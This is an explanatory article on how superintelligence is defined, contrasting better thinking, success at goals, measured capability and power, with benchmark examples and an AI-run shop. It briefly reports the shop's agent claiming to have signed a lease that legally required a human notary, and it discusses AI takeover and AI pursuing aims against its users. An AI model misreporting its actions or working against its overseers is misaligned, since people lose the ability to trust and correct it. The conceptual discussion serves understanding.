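# Superintelligence as superior thinking or superior power: how definitions of advanced AI differ and what they measure

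## Intelligence, capability and power: three different things to measure

Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), means artificial intelligence far above the human level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition in 2014, as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field of interest. The term usually appears alongside artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks. Neither term specifies exactly what a system has to be good at. By superintelligence, some writers mean a system that thinks better than people do. Others mean one that reaches its goals more reliably, scores higher than people on particular tests, or could overpower humanity in a conflict. A single system could fit some of these descriptions and not others.

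Definitions vary across the wider field too. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI systems. They vary partly because people define AI for different purposes, such as building it, studying its effects on society or regulating it. An engineer choosing a research target and a legislator deciding which companies a law should cover have good reasons to pick different definitions, but they can misunderstand each other if they use the same word and assume they mean the same thing.

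### Policy and situation

A *model* is a trained program, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text or images and produce text. A model becomes an *agent* when someone connects its output to something that acts. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, quoted in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), describes AI as the study of agents that "receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". For a software agent, the percept may be a web page or an email, and the action a click, a payment or a reply. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare systems.

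An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its actions, given what it has observed. Its *situation* is everything else about the position it acts from, including its money, tools, access, legal authority, allies and rivals. What an agent achieves depends on both. A dull investor with ten million dollars will probably end the year richer than a brilliant one with a thousand, so their bank balances don't show which of them is cleverer. An observer could compare their skill by giving both the same sum, and could measure the effect of the money by giving one investor first the small sum and then the large one.

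AI testers routinely make the first kind of comparison. Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark from the startup Andon Labs, simulates running a vending-machine business for a year. Every model starts with $500 and is scored on its final bank balance. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the technical report that accompanies the release), that model finished with $7,204 and the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 with $8,018. Since both ran the same simulated business with the same starting money, the gap of about $800 reflects their policies, plus any luck in the simulation.

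### One model in three deployments

The second kind of comparison keeps the model the same and changes its setting. Sonnet 4.6 is useful here because people have used it in very different settings. It is a mid-range model from February 2026, and later models have surpassed it.

In the first setting, Sonnet 4.6 only answers questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, and Sonnet 4.6 got 33.2% of them right without tools. The model cannot look up facts, run calculations or spend money here, so it can change the world only through a person who reads its answers.

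In the second setting, Sonnet 4.6 has a browser and a code interpreter, which runs the code the model writes. With these tools, it scored 49.0% on the same exam. In Anthropic's later test of another model, "with tools" meant web search, page retrieval, code execution and automatic condensing of long working notes, according to a summary under the title *Humanity's Last Exam*. The testers blocked web pages known to discuss the exam so that the model could not find the answers there. Nobody retrained Sonnet 4.6 between its two scores, so its gain of 15.8 percentage points on this exam came from the tools.

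Tools helped far less on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions that involve images. They raised Sonnet 4.6's score only from 74.5% to 75.6%, presumably because a search engine is little help in reading a diagram. Stronger models also gain less from tools on the exam itself. With tools, the later model in that summary, Claude Mythos Preview, rose from 56.8% to 64.7%. The software vendor Vellum reports figures from September 2026 in which Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 60.9% to 65.0%. The test conditions may have differed between these runs, but smaller gains make sense because a model that can already answer a question gains nothing from looking it up. How much a tool helps therefore depends on which model has it, so the contributions of policy and situation do not simply add up.

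The third setting adds money and staff. Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and put an agent running on Sonnet 4.6 in charge, with instructions to run it at a profit. The agent, called Luna, had a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. It designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours and hired the staff, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). It runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card. Luna can have goods delivered, pay contractors and direct two employees, and none of this required a better model than the one that took the exam. The comparison is imperfect because a Google model handles Luna's speech, as PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* notes.

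Its thinking is the same in all three settings, in the sense that the same trained model produces it. The tools increased its capability, and the money and authority increased its power.

That authority has limits, which also come from the agent's situation and would have applied to a more intelligent model in the same role. The agent claimed to have signed the lease, but the law required a human notary. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said that the lab helped with the lease and that the agent sometimes struggled with permits (quoted in SFist, 2026). The lab formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. When one of them arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, the agent recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

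The shop's results are harder to interpret, because they depend on both the agent's policy and its situation. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) puts monthly costs at about $14,300, against revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. These losses don't show that the model is a worse manager than its score on the simulated vending machine suggested. The rent alone is $7,500 a month, roughly the shop's entire revenue, and an experienced human shopkeeper might lose money there too. The founders never expected the shop to be lucrative. The agent's handling of the late worker is better evidence about its policy. It had written an attendance rule months earlier but failed to apply it until the lab told it to search its own records. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. Andon Labs plans to try new models in the shop as they come out, which would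 keep the premises and rent the same and show more directly how the choice of model affects the results.

### What the words leave open

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) sets intelligence aside because it has no agreed definition, and instead uses capability, meaning what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". This definition is sound as long as someone states the protocol. Otherwise, "the capability of Sonnet 4.6" could mean its exam score without tools (33.2%) or with them (49.0%).

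Whether people mean intelligence, capability or power can have major practical consequences. Anthropic's safety rules include a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Its staff judged that Sonnet 4.6 would fall short of such a researcher even with the same information and access. They also thought it plausible that models with highly effective scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, might come close. The company was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the stricter safety measures.

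The same question applies to the humans in any comparison. A physicist with a library and a computer is harder to outperform than one without them. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that people become more capable as their technology improves, so "human level" changes over time. A claim that an AI exceeds humans is incomplete unless it specifies which humans and what tools they may use.

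Computing time is also hard to classify as part of either the policy or the situation. Developers can set how long a model works on a problem before it acts. In the vending simulation, Sonnet 4.6 ended with $7,204 at the maximum setting and $6,625 at the one below. An average run at the maximum setting cost $265. Operators pay for computing time, as they do for a browser or a shop lease, but here it seems to have improved the model's choices. There is no natural boundary between thinking and resources, so anyone who wants to measure thinking alone has to say how much computation they allow.

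*Power* is the ability to change one's surroundings as one chooses, including against resistance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, use a shorter definition, "the ability to modify one's environment", and argue that power, rather than intelligence, is what matters in judging AI's effects. The shop's agent has some power by the shorter definition, since people stock shelves and come to work on its instructions, but very little once resistance counts, because the lab can cancel the card or overrule a decision whenever it likes. Petersson's forecast also depends on the surroundings, specifically on regulation and physical unpredictability. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he put full replacement by AI at zero years away for a vending-machine business, about two for a company like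 Walmart and about five for health care.

The choice of definition mattered little when no system came close to meeting any of them. At the end of 2026, whether an existing system qualifies depends on the definition. Models now exceed experts in some fields, such as mathematics, where AI agents have settled a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow, but the same generation of models is uneven elsewhere. Fable 5.1 completed only 41.7% of a set of computer-use tasks under strict scoring, although the testers gave it a zero wherever its safeguards intervened, so part of the shortfall is not due to inability. Genewein and colleagues regard current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count even as AGI. Someone who goes by scores in mathematics could call these systems superhuman today, but someone who requires breadth or the ability to prevail against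 human opposition would not. Meanwhile, legislators have begun to write definitions of superintelligence into bills.

Four definitions cover most uses of the word, and they differ most plainly in how they treat the situation.

| Superintelligence as | What must be far above the human level | Treatment of the situation | Sonnet 4.6 across the three deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better thinking | Reasoning, learning and choosing, in nearly every field | Left out | Unchanged |
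| Success at goals | Results of the agent's policy over a wide range of tasks | Averaged over many situations, the same ones for every agent | Unchanged |
| Measured capability | Scores on stated tasks | Fixed for each test, including the tools | Higher with a browser and code interpreter |
| Power | Ability to change the world as the agent chooses, even against resistance | Counted as part of the result | Higher with money and staff, within limits the lab can tighten |

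## Superintelligence as better thinking than humans

The oldest of these four definitions concerns thinking alone. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected such a machine to design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

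Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by its ability and argued separately about its effects. A reader can accept the definition and still doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow, for instance because building better machines also requires new chip factories and slow experiments. If Good had defined the machine as one that sets off an intelligence explosion, the explosion would have been true by definition, and the definition would not have helped to work out whether a very clever machine would cause one. Defining the machine by its ability also lets people with opposite expectations discuss the same thing. Good wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early, while Bostrom, who uses a very similar definition, thinks that building one could lead to human extinction.

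In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". It could run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. His better-known 2014 definition, which requires superiority "in virtually all domains of interest", also leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. Bostrom wanted to study what might produce a superintelligence and what might follow from one, so a definition that already included the consequences would not have suited his purpose. He argues separately that superior intellect would bring power. Under either definition, a superintelligence running on a sealed computer with no internet connection would still qualify as one.

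Bostrom changed his mind about whether superintelligence requires wisdom. His 1998 definition lists general wisdom among the fields in which a superintelligence excels, alongside scientific creativity and social skills, and in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) he still counted wisdom as part of intelligence. By 2014 he treated the two as separate. He was willing to call an organisation superintelligent if its extremely well-coordinated workers could run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, even if they neglected some catastrophic risk and brought about their own collapse. An AI that solved every technical problem while taking reckless risks would qualify under the later definition, but arguably not under the earlier one.

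### Faster, more numerous or better minds

In an *FAQ* he sent to an email list in 1998, Bostrom distinguished two ways to think better than humans. Weak superintelligence is a human-like brain running at a higher speed, while strong superintelligence is also qualitatively better. He wrote that no amount of speeding up a dog's brain would make it equivalent to a human's. His 2014 book distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

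A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster, by which Bostrom means several orders of magnitude. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The outside world would seem slow to such a mind. At ten thousand times human speed, half a second would seem to last well over an hour, whether the mind was watching a teacup fall or waiting for a person to reply or a machine part to move. Bostrom therefore expects it to prefer digital work. Its advantage would be greatest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where most of the work is thinking.

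A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Bostrom gives the example of an imaginary planet with Earth's technology and a million times its population. If one scientific genius is born for every ten billion people, the planet has 700,000 of them alive at once. Including this form is another change from 1998, when Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community because they were not intellects and did badly at many things that one person does easily, such as holding a conversation. In the later book, an organisation can qualify in principle, and today's organisations fall short only because their performance is far below the threshold.

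People disagree about how much a collective would gain from being larger. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, argues that a fast mind can generally do whatever a comparable collective can, without having to divide the work and pass messages. One participant in the group doubted that more people would produce proportionally more geniuses. He said there are now perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers as in the eighteenth century, but not a thousand times as many of Mozart's calibre. Using four lists of important advances, he had calculated that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, since nobody can read or fund everything. Others replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. One of them, who worked on graphene, a single layer of carbon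 atoms, said that the first experiments had won a Nobel prize and were simple enough for many laboratories to do, but that a few years later a publishable result took far more difficult work.

These calculations were informal, and another participant noted that both explanations fit the same figures. The two explanations have different implications for AI. Copies of one program can share what they learn much faster than human scientists can, which would reduce the organisational losses, but no amount of sharing would restore the supply of easy discoveries.

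Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to describe, because nobody has encountered an example. Bostrom defines it as a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively, and gives two reasons to think the idea makes sense. The first is that some animals lack human abilities despite having large brains or intensive training. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, and chimpanzees can be trained intensively by humans, yet none of them acquires complex language or makes long-term plans. The difference seems to lie in how their brains work. The second is that some people lack one very specific ability. Someone with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune but is otherwise normal, which suggests that ordinary musical ability depends on specialised circuits. Other circuits may be possible that no human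 has, and a mind with them might easily do things that no human can.

One objection is that the difference between quality and speed disappears in principle. *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*, a mailing-list reply, argues that if a superintelligence is a computer program, people could carry out its steps by hand, and so with enough time and resources could do whatever it does. Bostrom's book answers by distinguishing direct from indirect reach. A mind's direct reach is what it can do as it stands, and its indirect reach includes everything it could do after first building better minds or tools. All three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, and so does present-day humanity, if people can eventually build a superintelligence. The forms differ in direct reach and in how soon they could extend it. Any comparison between a machine and humans therefore has to limit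 how long the humans have and what they may build in that time. Later writers have had to set those limits explicitly.

The three forms also differ in how cleanly they separate thinking from resources. An operator can get speed and numbers by buying more computers, but quality superintelligence has to come from a better policy. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth of about 1.5 times in computing per dollar, 2.5 times in spending on hardware and 3 times in the efficiency of algorithms, then round the result down from a little over 11. Ten more years at that rate would be enough to run ten billion copies of a present-day AI for each one running now, which is more than the number of people on Earth. If the work divided well enough, those copies could form a collective superintelligence without any single copy reasoning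 better than before.

### Which humans

Good and Bostrom both say that the machine must be far better than people. Applying this to an actual system requires deciding which people it must outperform, at which tasks and by how much.

The least demanding comparison is with an ordinary person. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI. A system at the "Competent" level roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and Genewein and colleagues use that level as their definition of AGI. A system at the highest level outperforms individual experts. Good's "any man however clever" and Bostrom's "best human brains" belong near this top level because both compare the machine with individual people.

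Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at designing machines could design an even better machine. But large organisations build today's AI systems, and a machine that is better at AI research than each of a company's engineers may still be worse at it than the whole company. An intelligence explosion would require the machine to outperform the group that built it. Many copies of the machine working together might do so, but then the argument depends on the number of copies and how well they cooperate, as well as on how clever each one is.

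Genewein and colleagues define an ASI as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology available in 2010. The system must also be faster, by a factor of perhaps ten or more. In about a year, it would have to do better than 20,000 experts do in a decade, which is 200,000 person-years of work. A group that size is comparable to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, and it may organise itself in whatever way works best, including by giving the problem to its most brilliant member. Because the bar is so high, Genewein and colleagues can treat millions of copies of one AI as a single system without deciding whether the copies are an individual or a group.

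The bar works best as a guide to scale, because nobody can run the human side of the experiment. Research fields are never perfectly coordinated, and they don't spend ten years on one problem. The AI result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow shows how hard the bar is to apply even to one task. Mathematicians had tried for decades to settle the question, but never with twenty thousand specialists working to a common plan, and nobody knows what such a group would have found.

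The most demanding definitions compare AI with humanity as a whole. In his 2014 book, Bostrom describes a machine that first reaches the level of an individual human, then the combined intellectual ability of humanity, and finally "strong superintelligence", which vastly exceeds that combined ability. In 1998 he had used the same phrase for a qualitatively better mind. The website Keep the Future Human also reserves the term superintelligence for intellectual feats beyond any collection of humans. The minimum it suggests is many AIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at a hundred times human speed and coordinating extremely well.

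People who worry about an AI takeover have also proposed the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI overwhelmingly more intelligent than humanity as a whole. They did so partly because companies and commentators had begun to use "superintelligence" for systems that are brilliant at some programming tasks and unreliable at others, and introducing a new term seemed easier than defending the old one. The new term also separates two kinds of AI that call for different precautions. An AI somewhat smarter than any one person might be manageable, at least while its operators watch it and limit how many copies they run. Humanity could keep up with an overwhelming superintelligence only by becoming smarter by a comparable amount, or by already having very strong defences run by other AIs.

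A critic of the term replied that an AI could overwhelm humanity without being far more intelligent than it. A moderately superhuman AI might win against a disorganised society that fails to notice it in time, but lose to one with good countermeasures. Whether an AI is overwhelming therefore depends on the surrounding world as well as on the AI. Supporters of the term accept this and see it as useful, because it means that people can avoid the danger either by not building such a system or by strengthening society. However, accepting it means they give up a purely cognitive definition.

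| Definition | Compared with | Range of tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any individual, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts, with ten years and 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks of human interest | Reliably better, and perhaps ten times faster |
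| Overwhelming superintelligence | All humanity | Strategy above all | Too large for humanity to close without changing itself |

### Which tasks, and by how much

Every writer in this tradition excludes machines that excel at only one thing. Calculators have beaten people at arithmetic for decades, and bats interpret sonar better than any human. Bostrom says the chess program Deep Fritz is smart only within chess, and suggests naming the field when discussing a narrower superiority, as in "engineering superintelligence". Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, for the same reason.

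The wording at the other end is looser, since "practically every field" and "virtually all domains of interest" allow some exceptions without specifying how many or how serious. An AI that surpassed everyone at everything except tying shoelaces would surely qualify. The case is harder if the exception is noticing its own mistakes, because that weakness would affect its work in every other field.

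What counts as "of interest" also depends on the date. Some definitions of AGI refer to economically valuable tasks, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this set changes as AI improves. Once a machine does a job cheaply, the job loses much of its economic value, and people move to work machines cannot yet do. Even if AI eventually did everything people do for a living today, people might by then be doing new valuable tasks better than AI could. AI could therefore keep improving and still not meet a definition tied to valuable work. Fixing the list of tasks at a particular date avoids this problem, but people will care less about those tasks over time.

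Margins are even harder to specify, because intelligence has no agreed unit. Speed and the number of copies do have units, but for quality Bostrom offers only a comparison, in which the machine must exceed humans by at least as much as humans exceed elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. This conveys the size of the gap he has in mind, but nobody could use it to decide a borderline case. He says he would rather trust readers to interpret "much faster" sensibly than remove all vagueness.

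One way around the problem is to express better thinking as an amount of ordinary thinking. Genewein and colleagues in effect do this when they compare an AI with a set number of experts working for a set number of years. Their method gives a usable threshold even where adding more thinkers cannot make up for lower-quality thinking. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equivalent of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, and he suspects that some scientific and strategic problems are similar. A machine that solved such a problem would clearly pass the test, but it would beat twenty million experts as well as twenty thousand, so the number of experts would no longer indicate how far ahead it was.

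A milestone can also be defined by what people would give up. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AGI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This replaces an abstract margin with a decision managers could face. The milestone covers only one occupation, and it compares how much the AI and the engineers each contribute to the company. A company might prefer its AI to its engineers and still lose a great deal by dismissing them, so the milestone can arrive well before the AI works as well without the engineers as with them.

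### People with tools

All these comparisons depend on separating humans from machines, which Narayanan and Kapoor think can't be done. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. In their view, human intelligence is special because it can use tools and absorb other intelligences into its own. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate, which Narayanan and Kapoor say makes them "superintelligent" by comparison. Human ability grew through knowledge and technology, and AI is another technology.

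Part of this argument holds for almost any AI, however intelligent. A team of people using an AI can always hand in the AI's own answer, so the team need never score lower than the AI working alone. This would be true even if no human could follow the AI's reasoning. Chess is already close to that point. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the human in a human–AI chess team can hardly do better than defer to the program. Such a team can always match the program, but it would be odd to conclude from this that chess programs do not surpass people at chess.

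Even this weak inequality holds only if the people have time to consult the AI, they don't overrule it when it is right, and it is working for them. When an AI pursues its own aims against its users, they no longer have its help, so the comparison shouldn't count it among their tools. Narayanan and Kapoor answer the point about time by noting that few real tasks require superhuman speed, and that where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole.

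Their more interesting claim is empirical. They expect people to keep adding something in most areas, so that T stays clearly above A, because human limits matter less in most real tasks than in chess. Their main test cases are forecasting and persuasion. Evidence about particular tasks can count for or against this prediction, but the first part of the argument doesn't support it, since T would be at least A even if people contributed nothing.

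Genewein and colleagues address the same problem by giving the human experts only ten years and the technology of 2010. If the experts could use any technology they can invent, they could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then giving it the task. This is Bostrom's indirect reach, and it would make superintelligence impossible by definition. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years is too little time to build an ASI from 2010 technology. The experts would have computers, the internet and a large scientific literature, but none of the language models that people now use for research.

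Bostrom had already made a similar comparison. He defined collective superintelligence relative to the level of the early twenty-first century, and remarked that modern humanity might come close to qualifying by the standards of the Pleistocene, when the human population was perhaps a thousandth of today's. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with him on the history, but they take it as a reason to stop talking about superintelligence rather than to attach a date to the comparison, as Bostrom does.

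A fixed date makes the comparison definite, but the result becomes less useful over time. In 2040, a system might easily beat the experts of 2010 and still add little to what people could do with their other tools. This doesn't matter for measuring how well the system thinks. But judging whether a government could still restrain it requires comparing it with the people of 2040 and all their tools, including other AIs, except the system itself.

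Genewein and colleagues also consider a test that doesn't depend on dates, which they call "human obsolescence". A system would count as an ASI if it did about as well alone as it did together with a large group of humans. In the notation above, T would be approximately equal to A. An AI that solved 80 out of 100 problems alone and 95 with the group would fail the test, because the people would still be contributing. It would pass if the joint score were also 80. This test suits the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor well, because it lets people use the AI and measures how much they add. Both sides could agree in advance on what result would prove them wrong.

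Genewein and colleagues nevertheless prefer the dated version, for two reasons. Obsolescence may be a much higher bar, since people might go on improving an AI's results long after it had surpassed unaided humans. Its name could also mislead, because even if people added nothing to the quality of the thinking, someone would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile. The second reason counts more against the name than the test. The first is a good reason if the definition is meant to warn that AI has become far more capable than unaided experts, but the higher bar is better for deciding whether human judgement still improves the outcome.

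### Strange intelligence

The comparison so far has assumed that "more intelligent" has a clear meaning once the people, tasks and tools are specified. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that it does in general. They reject the picture of AI advancing along a single scale, from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. A system can do well with some goals and environments and badly with others, so its intelligence has as many dimensions as there are kinds of goal and environment.

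Turning all this into one number requires dividing the whole range of thinking into types of task, deciding how much each type counts, scoring the system on every one, and choosing a rule for combining the scores. Each step involves choices that could reasonably be made differently, so one scheme might give a system an intelligence of 3.56 and another, equally plausible, might give it a very different number. IQ tests may partly avoid this problem in humans, because people who do well on the puzzles may tend to do well at other things. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that any such correlation was found in one species. Language models can score above the human average on these tests, but this does not show that they are better than average at everything else.

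Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that almost no person would make, sometimes within the same field. An image classifier may recognise objects reliably in a wide range of conditions and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics often take such errors as proof that the system understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them with optical illusions, which fool nearly all humans without showing that humans lack intelligence. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 suggest that some classifiers fooled by altered pictures are responding consistently to real patterns that people can't see.

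On this view, a bizarre mistake or a brilliant result in one field is only weak evidence about a system's general ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages over even very capable machines, as long as AI works differently from the human brain. They therefore think a mixture of superhuman strengths and subhuman weaknesses is much more likely than a superintelligence that surpasses people at virtually everything.

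A defender of the cognitive definition can reply that superintelligence does not need a single scale. Suppose there are just two kinds of task, and people score 60 on both. An AI that scores 95 on the first and 40 on the second is ahead if the two count equally, with an average of 67.5. If the second counts three times as much as the first, the AI's average falls to 53.75 and it is behind. The result here depends on the choice of weights, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel say. But an AI that scores 95 and 65 is ahead whatever the weights, because it is better at both. For any number of tasks, a system that is at least as good as another at every task and better at some has a higher average as long as every task gets some weight.

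This reply works better for superintelligence than for AGI. A "human level" system would be stronger than people in some ways and weaker in others, so whether it is at human level overall can't be settled until someone decides how to weight its abilities. A machine that surpassed people in every way wouldn't raise this problem. The objection would then apply mainly to the assumption that AI will become humanlike before it surpasses humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, following the philosopher Susan Schneider, warn that anyone who waits for a humanlike stage before expecting superintelligence may be caught off guard. People who worry about superintelligence can fully accept this warning.

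The reply is weaker against the definitions as worded, which require superiority in *virtually* all domains. Once even one exception is allowed, it matters again how domains are weighted and counted. Handling objects with five fingers could count as one domain or as fifty, with separate entries for threading a needle, peeling an orange and setting a broken bone. An AI that was bad at all of these would fall short in one domain on the first list and fifty on the second, and no fact about the AI determines which list is right.

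A defender can narrow the claim to a purpose. For someone worried about AI that improves itself, the relevant tasks are those of AI research, and an AI's clumsiness with oranges doesn't matter. This choice of tasks isn't arbitrary, but it defines superintelligence only for that purpose, which is closer to Bostrom's "engineering superintelligence" than to his general one. A defender who wants to keep the general claim can look for evidence that abilities in AI systems rise together. If they do, a single number would lose little information. The defender can also choose the weights openly and apply the same ones to every agent, as the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did when they defined intelligence as average success across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more.

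## Intelligence as success at reaching goals

Legg and Hutter based their average on a definition in ordinary language. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected ten definitions of intelligence from psychologists and looked for common features. Most described a person who deals with something outside themselves, succeeds or fails at some goal, and has to learn because the situation is partly unfamiliar. Legg and Hutter condensed these features into "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which is now a common definition in AI research.

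Under this definition, intelligence depends only on results. Reasoning, planning and memory count because they help an agent succeed, and any useful ability that humans lack would count for the same reason. Legg and Hutter accept that even an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would be intelligent if it performed well enough.

Defining intelligence by results makes it similar to power. A general can achieve goals that a private can't, mostly because the general has an army. Whether the definition separates intelligence from power depends on what "ability" includes, which Legg and Hutter's formula specifies.

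### The formula term by term

The formula describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In Legg and Hutter's example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. A good player also watches the results and changes the guess if the coins seem biased. The rewards define the task, so chess and shopkeeping are different environments.

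The intelligence of a policy π is Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where Υ is the Greek letter upsilon. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that gives a total reward of at most 1.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the policy earns in that environment, averaged over chance events. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes two bits to describe has a weight of 1/4, and one that takes three has a weight of 1/8.

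Infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, so some must have more weight than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests.

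The weighting also prevents luck from being counted as intelligence. Suppose a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn, handing over the note only if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note a sensible player will be saying yes every time, but the stranger plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. That player does better in this environment, but the sensible player does better in the simpler environments where the pattern continues, which are given more weight.

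Narrow systems score badly on Legg and Hutter's measure. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue earned a very high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere. They rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one, because that program can learn something in many environments.

The formula has no term for what an agent owns. An environment might start an agent with a million dollars, but it would give every other agent the same amount. The formula therefore compares policies across the same set of situations.

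### AIXI, the highest possible score

The policy with the highest score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined in earlier work. AIXI starts by giving every computable environment some probability of being the real one, with higher probabilities for simpler environments. After each observation, it shifts probability towards the environments that predicted that observation. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward across all the futures those environments allow. It experiments only when the information is likely to bring more reward than the experiment gives up.

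Nobody can build AIXI, because running it would require knowing K, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Finding that program would mean ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run for a very long time and no general method can tell which will ever finish. The exact score of any other agent can't be computed for the same reason. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing the agent in environments made from randomly generated programs. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops an approximation that can be used to evaluate real agents.

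Genewein and colleagues place AIXI at the top of a continuous scale, with ASI somewhere below it and human-level AGI lower still. They set no numerical threshold for AGI or ASI. The scale therefore shows that intelligence in this sense has a maximum, but not how far below it people are. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would fall. Much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as people across all computable environments.

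The maximum also describes how well an agent learns, not how much it already knows. AIXI begins with no information about Earth, so an agent that already has some can beat it on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, although Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that a trained language model should be compared with an AIXI trained on the same data. Even then, a specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular benchmark. AIXI's advantage is certain only as the range of tasks becomes very broad.

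In the standard theory, AIXI does its thinking outside its environment, so nothing that happens there can damage its reasoning or give it a faster computer. A real AI runs on chips that cost money, and it might use its earnings to rent more of them. Its success would then change how well it thinks, which makes its thinking harder to separate from its resources. Genewein and colleagues describe recent work that extends the theory to agents that are part of the world they reason about.

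### How the weights change the ranking

A small example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose only two environments exist. Environment A takes two bits to describe and environment B takes three. Agent X does very well in A and poorly in B, while agent Y is mediocre in A and perfect in B.

| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Total if A counts 1/4 and B 1/8 | Total if A counts 1/8 and B 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
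| Agent X | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.275 | 0.2125 |
| Agent Y | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |

With the original weights, X scores 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.275 and leads Y. Swapping the weights puts Y ahead by a wider margin, although neither agent has changed.

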